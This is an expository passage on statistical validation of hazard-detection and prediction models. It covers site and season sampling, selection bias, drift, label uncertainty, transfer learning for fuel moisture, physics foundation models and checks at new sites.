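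The bound limits how common failures are, but a test can still miss them. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with an invented device that has 2,500 possible states, a small cluster of which break the safety limit. Of 100 tests, each covering 90 random states, 45 found no violation. A cluster covering a little under 1% of the states would produce that result. This is consistent with the formula, which implies only that violations are rarer than a few per cent.

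### Seasons and years as the sample

An hourly monitor produces 8,760 readings in a year but covers only one winter. The design effect and both bounds therefore apply to periods as they do to sites. Five fire seasons without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 45% of seasons at 95% confidence, and waiting 59 years to lower that bound to 5% is impractical. Archived data can add more seasons if the sensors and labels have stayed comparable.

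A developer with records from 2021 to 2025 can hold out each year in turn, as with sites. This gives five scores, but four come from models trained partly on later years, whose data would not be available in real use. Alternatively, the developer can train on 2021 and test on 2022, then train on 2021 and 2022 and test on 2023, and so on. This gives four scores, and the earliest models have little training data, but it imitates real use. Thorossian recommends training on early periods and testing on later ones because this exposes drift, such as a gradual change in background noise. A random split hides such drift, as the forecasts of Kīlauea's collapses showed.

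A split by date can also divide a single event. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of forecasts of fine-particle pollution from California wildfires, notes that one fire can last for months. A simple split by date may put its first weeks in training and its later weeks in the test, with the same weather, source and background in both. The researchers instead divided the data into five parts and kept all the data for each pairing of a fire and a monitoring station in one part. A stricter split would keep all stations that recorded the same fire in one part, since they measure the same smoke.

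Ten sites observed over four years give 40 site-years but far fewer than 40 independent tests, because one heatwave can affect all ten sites and one badly placed sensor can affect all four years of data from its site. To predict performance at a new site in a new year, the developer has to remove both the test site and the test year from training. This leaves 27 site-years for training and one for testing.

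Which variation matters also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose sensitivity varies between sites with a standard deviation of 8 points and, independently, between years with a standard deviation of 5. For a new site in a new year, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 5²), or 9.4 points. For a site where the system has already run for several years, only the 5-point variation between years remains. The operator's own records are then a better guide than a multi-site test, provided that enough real events occur at the site to measure sensitivity.

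### What a well-run test can establish

Data leakage, such as a network recognising individual bearings, cannot explain a model's score at a site that played no part in training or tuning. Scores from several such sites estimate the model's average performance, and their spread shows how far one site may differ from that average. Debray and colleagues warn against reading validation as a verdict of "good" or "poor", because its purpose is to measure performance. For the five invented sites, average sensitivity is 0.86, with a real chance that it will be much lower at the next site.

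A score of 0.70 at one site, measured with enough events, proves that the system can fail, while good results at five sites only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. The maker can also look for the cause by comparing that site's sensor spacing, wind and background with those of the other four, and then test the suspected cause deliberately.

Tests at several sites also compare two models more precisely than they measure either one. Suppose a second detector, tested on the same releases, scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.78. Its average is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.99, which lies almost entirely within the first detector's interval of 0.74 to 0.99. But it scores higher than the first at every site, by 0.036 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.067 for the average difference. A difficult site is difficult for both detectors,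 so most of the variation between sites cancels out when the scores are subtracted site by site.

Validation across sites works only if the researcher compares the models site by site, because pooling all the tests lets one large site decide the result. GeoPhysAdapter's improvement in the pooled data came mostly from landslide events where the original model had raised many false alarms. When the developers gave each event equal weight, the number of errors still fell consistently, but the interval for the gain in overlap with the true landslides could include zero.

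A test result has to be read together with the conditions of the test. Lin and colleagues make this point about automated cars, whose safety record covers only the roads and weather in which they have driven. A useful report on the invented detector would list, next to each site's score, the type of facility, the range of leak sizes and wind speeds, the number of sensors per acre and the months covered. A buyer could then check whether the new plant falls within those ranges before relying on the interval.

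## What success at several sites does not show

The prediction interval and the pass-or-fail bound for a new site both assume that nobody had a reason to expect the tested sites to be easier than the rest. Developers often do have a reason, because they test where an operator lets them in, a road reaches the equipment and staff can help if something breaks.

### Easy sites and copied facilities

Suppose a gas company has 100 sites. A detector catches 90% of leaks at the 70 flat, staffed sites and 60% at the 30 remote sites in narrow valleys, so the average across all sites is 81%. A developer who tests at 20 of the staffed sites gets 90%, with little variation between sites, and testing the other 50 staffed sites would not change the result. A random sample of 20 from all 100 sites would include about six remote ones. If some operators refuse access, the developer should report how many,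 because their sites may differ from those tested.

Medical researchers have measured this effect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of models that diagnose ovarian cancer, at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model separated malignant from benign tumours better at the specialist centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 there and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. A developer who tested the models only at specialist centres would have overstated how well they work in an ordinary hospital.

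Another problem is that test facilities copy one another. Laboratories that follow EN 54 build nearly the same room, with a flat ceiling and no staircase. If a fire detector does 15 percentage points worse in a stairwell, all of these laboratories will miss the loss, however many there are. Averaging over more facilities reduces the error that varies between them but not the error they share. METEC and TADI wrote the latest protocol for gas monitors together, which makes their results easier to compare but means both sites may leave out the same things.

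### Region, season and equipment change together

Three regions, four seasons and three types of sensor make 36 combinations. A site that runs one type of sensor for a year covers four of them, and three such sites cover 12. If each region has its own type of sensor, no analysis can separate the effect of the region from that of the sensor.

| Design, run for one year | Sites | Combinations covered | What remains mixed up |
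|---|---|---|---|
| One site per region, each with its own sensor type | 3 | 12 | Region and sensor |
| One site per region, all three sensor types side by side | 3 | 36 | Region and the quirks of its one site |
| Two sites per region, all three sensor types side by side | 6 | 36 | Season and that year's weather |

The second design needs six extra sets of sensors but no extra sites. As few as eight well-chosen combinations would be enough to estimate the three effects if they simply added up, but often they don't. For example, a lens may fog only in winter in a humid region, and tests in a dry region in winter and a humid region in summer would not show this.

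In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to recognise types of scene in a collection of aerial photographs of the kind that drones take in disaster response. They then tested the networks on two collections that other teams had assembled independently. Accuracy was 97% to 99% on the original collection, 88% to 93% on the second and 84% to 91% on the third. The collections differ in the places they cover and in how the images were taken, and Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate any one cause of the drop in accuracy.

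Researchers can sometimes estimate afterwards how much of a drop in performance came from each cause, if they recorded the right variables. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for heart disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new patients. The median was 0.68 after adjustment for differences between the patients, so about a third of the drop came from the mix of patients and the rest had other causes.

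Differences in equipment can also raise a model's score. In another of their examples, a network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it dropped to 0.52, about the same as guessing. A leak detector's score could rise in the same way if an operator had put its newest sensors at the sites that leak most.

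### Familiar facilities and uncertain truth

A maker that repeatedly returns to METEC may tune its software to the centre's fixed leak points. Single-blind testing does not prevent this, because it hides the time and rate of each release but not the site's layout.

The test centre could measure the effect by running a maker's old and new software on recordings from METEC and on recordings from a site the maker has never visited. If the new version is better only on the METEC recordings, the maker has probably tuned it to the facility. The centre could also keep some release points in reserve and publish the number of attempts next to each score.

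Tests at working sites avoid this problem, but nobody knows for certain which leaks occurred. Suppose a site has 50 large leaks and 50 small ones in a year, and a monitor detects 48 of the large and 20 of the small, or 68% overall. Inspectors with cameras find all the large leaks but only 10 of the small ones, of which the monitor detected 4. The monitor therefore detected 52 of the 60 leaks on the inspectors' list, or 87%. This score is too high because the inspectors and the monitor both tend to miss small leaks, and repeating the comparison at 20 more sites would give the same inflated score.

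Dead wood burns more readily when it is dry, so fire agencies track its moisture, the weight of water as a percentage of the wood's dry weight. Weather stations across the United States measure it with a probe in a half-inch pine dowel. A team at the University of Colorado Denver and San Jose State University trained a neural network to predict this moisture, using readings from the Rocky Mountain region. On stations and dates held out of training, its typical error was about 3 percentage points.

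In *Transfer Learning for Dead Fuel Moisture Prediction Using Time-Warped Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hirschi, Mandel and Kochanski (2026) then applied the network to an Oklahoma field study from 1996 and 1997, in which researchers had weighed the dowels instead. After one heavy rain the dowels reached nearly 50% moisture, but the network's prediction peaked at about 27%. The team traced the low prediction to the training sensors, most of which seem unable to read above that peak. The typical error was 6.8 points across all measurements and 3.2 points for those of 30% or less.

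Testing on held-out stations could not have revealed the fault, because those stations had the same kind of sensor. The fault did little harm here, since most dead fuel will not carry a fire at either 27% or 50% moisture, but it would matter a great deal in a gas sensor or a thermometer.

### After the test ends

A maker may release new software the week after its last test, so that the published scores apply to a version no customer runs. Sensors also age, and the climate warms. Reporting rules can change too. Lin and colleagues point out that California has widened its rules for automated cars beyond the old disengagement reports, so a trend that spans the change would partly reflect the new rules.

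Van Calster and colleagues describe a slow change in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| EuroSCORE | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed that the predicted risks had become nearly three times too high. In a hazard detector, this kind of error makes a threshold produce more or fewer alarms than intended.

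Acting on a model's warnings can also make the model look less accurate than it is. If a vibration monitor warns of a failing bearing and the crew replaces it, the machine does not break down, and the log shows an alarm with no failure after it. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about risk scores that lead doctors to treat patients in time. The plant can find out whether a bearing was failing by cutting open every one it removes, which costs little compared with a breakdown.

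### Whether a model can be valid in general

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all. People and measurements differ from place to place and change over time, so a test describes only the places and period it covered. Good results at tens of varied, recent locations would reassure them but not guarantee success at the next one. They object to journals that require "an external validation" of every new model, because authors may respond by reporting one favourable setting. They want more validation than is usual now, with a local study before each new use, followed by monitoring and updating.

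Their strongest evidence is a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19, which other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times the actual number of deaths, or only about half.

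Their remedy is hard to apply to hazards. They mention a rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. A large hospital can collect those in a reasonable time. A gas plant with one real leak a month would need more than eight years to collect even 100, and a sound bridge would never reach that number, so local validation of a hazard model has to rely mostly on staged events.

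The opposing view is that some models need no such test, because the physics is the same everywhere. Dead wood offers a good case for it. A stick's moisture moves towards a level set by the air around it, at a speed that depends on its thickness. With one step per hour,

m_t = a · m_(t−1) + (1 − a) · X_t, where a = e^(−1/τ)

Here m is the stick's moisture, X is the level at which it would settle in the current weather, and τ is the time lag, the number of hours the stick takes to cover 63% of the distance to X. Foresters sort sticks into classes with lags of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. Automatic sensors exist only for the 10-hour class.

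Hirschi's doctoral thesis, *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), uses this equation to adapt the 10-hour network to the other classes. Parameters called forget-gate biases control how much of its memory the network retains from hour to hour, and thicker sticks need a longer memory. Hirschi proves that for an idealised network with a single memory unit, shifting this bias and its counterpart for new input is enough to change the time lag. In the real network, the method fits two numbers to the new data and changes 128 of 21,825 parameters.

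The table gives the moisture of a stick that starts at 30% in air where it would settle at 10%, the forget-gate bias shift that the equation implies for the idealised network, and the average shift that Hirschi found by fitting.

| Class | Moisture after 10 hours | Shift implied by the equation | Fitted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | 10.0% | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| 10-hour | 17.4% | 0 | 0 (starting point) |
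| 100-hour | 28.1% | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 1,000-hour | 29.8% | +4.7 | +1.2 |

The fitted shifts had the expected sign for the 1-hour and 100-hour classes in all 100 training runs. For the 1,000-hour class they ranged from −4.2 to +3.8, and their average was smaller than for the 100-hour class when it should have been larger. The network had trained on 48-hour sequences, which may be too short for it to learn a memory of several weeks. Its predictions were still useful, with typical errors of 2.4 points for the 100-hour class and 2.2 for the 1,000-hour class, close to those of methods that retrained far more of the network.

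In the thesis, Hirschi could not test whether any of this holds in other places, because all the measurements for the other classes came from one field near Slapout, Oklahoma. They covered less than two years, and the test period was about the last four months. Hirschi argues that a method that adjusts two numbers is less likely to overfit to one field than one that retrains thousands. The argument is sensible, but data from one site cannot confirm it. Hirschi plans to use samples that fire agencies collect across the country, although these come at most once every two weeks.

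The physics-based alternative has the same gap. The Nelson model, which calculates how heat and water move through a stick, is part of the US fire danger rating system, and researchers calibrated it on the same Oklahoma data. If its predictions for a forest in Oregon matched the adapted network's, that could be partly because both models were fitted to data from the same field.

### Do networks learn the physics?

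Another version of the argument is that a network trained on enough physical data will learn the underlying laws and can then apply them anywhere. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five designs of physics foundation model, which are large networks pretrained on simulations of many physical systems. They simulated eight systems, including waves, turbulent flow and chemical reactions, and had each model predict the next ten frames of a simulation from five.

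They then changed the test by varying the complexity of the starting pattern and the time between frames, which affects how fast the system seems to move. They trained on gaps of two, three and four simulation steps and also tested on gaps of one and five.

For the wave equation, error at the unfamiliar gaps was about nine times as high as under the training conditions, although the equation and the wave speed had not changed. For some other systems, including one of the chemical reactions, error stayed near the training level or fell in many of the shifted tests. Across all systems, error rose by a median factor of 1.9 for an unfamiliar gap and 1.3 for an unfamiliar starting pattern.

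The usual remedies helped only in some cases. In 15 of 40 combinations of network design and system, the pretrained network did worse than the same network trained from scratch. Larger pretrained versions did worse than the small one in a quarter of the comparisons. Training on more complex examples lowered the error at unfamiliar gaps from 0.436 to 0.424, but the error under the training conditions fell by a larger proportion.

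The models' typical error on the simplest system was about 1%, so even a high ratio there may mean a tolerable error. But all the data were simulated, with no noise or faulty sensors, and field conditions would probably widen the gaps.

The benchmark is good evidence that a network can predict well without having learned the underlying physical law. This evidence doesn't apply to a model with the law written into it, since a program that solves the wave equation can handle any gap between frames. Such a model can still fail because its inputs or assumptions are wrong, as NIST's fire simulator did when a mattress burned faster in a closed bedroom than in the open. A known mechanism is a reason to run fewer local tests and to focus them on what the mechanism leaves out. For dead wood, that would mean spending little effort on drying rates and more on the sensors and weather data.

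### Checks at the new site

The first opportunity is commissioning, when the installers can stage a few events before anyone relies on the system. How much these add depends on how widely sites differ. If sensitivity varies between sites with mean p₀ and standard deviation s, a standard way to combine the earlier sites with n local releases is

estimate = (w · p₀ + releases detected) / (w + n), where w = p₀(1 − p₀)/s² − 1

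The detection rates at the five invented sites in the previous section had a mean of 0.864 and a standard deviation of 0.099, so w is about 11. The 5,000 releases at those sites give the new customer about as much information as 11 releases at the customer's own plant. If the installers run 20 local releases and the detector catches 14, the estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.76. Each release takes two hours, including time for the air to clear, so 20 take a working week. Spreading them over several months would be better, because releases in a single week share that week's weather.

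For some hazards, field tests can use only a substitute, such as test smoke in an occupied house or sandbags on a bridge. These tests show that the sensors and software respond, but not that they would detect the real hazard.

Staging events after a monitor is deployed can reveal a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an operator runs three small releases a month and calls the maker if the monitor misses at least two. A healthy monitor that catches 90% of releases fails this check 2.8% of the time, or about once in three years. If sensitivity drops to 50%, the monitor fails the check half the time, so the operator finds out after two months on average. One release a month would be cheaper, but a single miss would be weak evidence of a problem because a healthy monitor also misses one in ten.

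A silent trial measures the site's own false alarm rate, but it needs to be longer than people expect. Thirty days without a false alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one every ten days, and they cover only one season.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed meanings

Software can also compare each new reading with the training data and warn when it looks unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues connect this check to the operational design domain, the written set of conditions for which a maker claims that a system is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign lies outside that domain, so a list of permitted conditions is enough to catch it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the car may have had too few examples to learn it, and catching that problem requires a comparison with the training data.

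Almansour and Tonguz tested such comparisons on their aerial images. Methods that judge one image at a time separated familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. Methods that compare a batch of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training set generally did better as the batch grew, but they have to wait for the batch to fill. A drone can fill one in seconds, while a bridge monitor that takes one reading an hour would need almost three days to collect 64.

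More basically, these methods miss any concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, as in the experiment with consumer loans. At a gas site, for example, a harmless vent might cause 5% of readings to be high. The operator shuts the vent, and in the same week a corroded valve starts to leak and causes equally high readings 5% of the time. High readings now come from a leak instead of a harmless vent, but the readings as a whole look the same as before.

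Conversely, one change in the inputs can have two possible causes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one experiment the customers became less active. In another, a simulated data fault replaced the activity of half of them with zeros.

Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score without new labels by using importance weighting, which assumes that the same input still has the same meaning. The estimate was off by 0.01 after the real change in behaviour and by 0.16 after the fault, where assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09. A method designed for data faults was off by 0.41 after the change in behaviour and by 0.05 after the fault. The same problem arises with a gas sensor whose data link fills gaps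 with zeros, because clean air and a broken link look alike in the readings. A log of dropped connections would distinguish them.

Random inspections can reveal a change in what readings mean, but how quickly they do so depends on the type of error. A crew that checked a few high readings each month would find the corroded valve on its first visit. Missed leaks take much longer to find. If one quiet hour in 1,000 hides a leak, a crew that checks 20 random quiet hours a month will take about four years, on average, to find one. With a staged release, the crew can test for misses in an afternoon.
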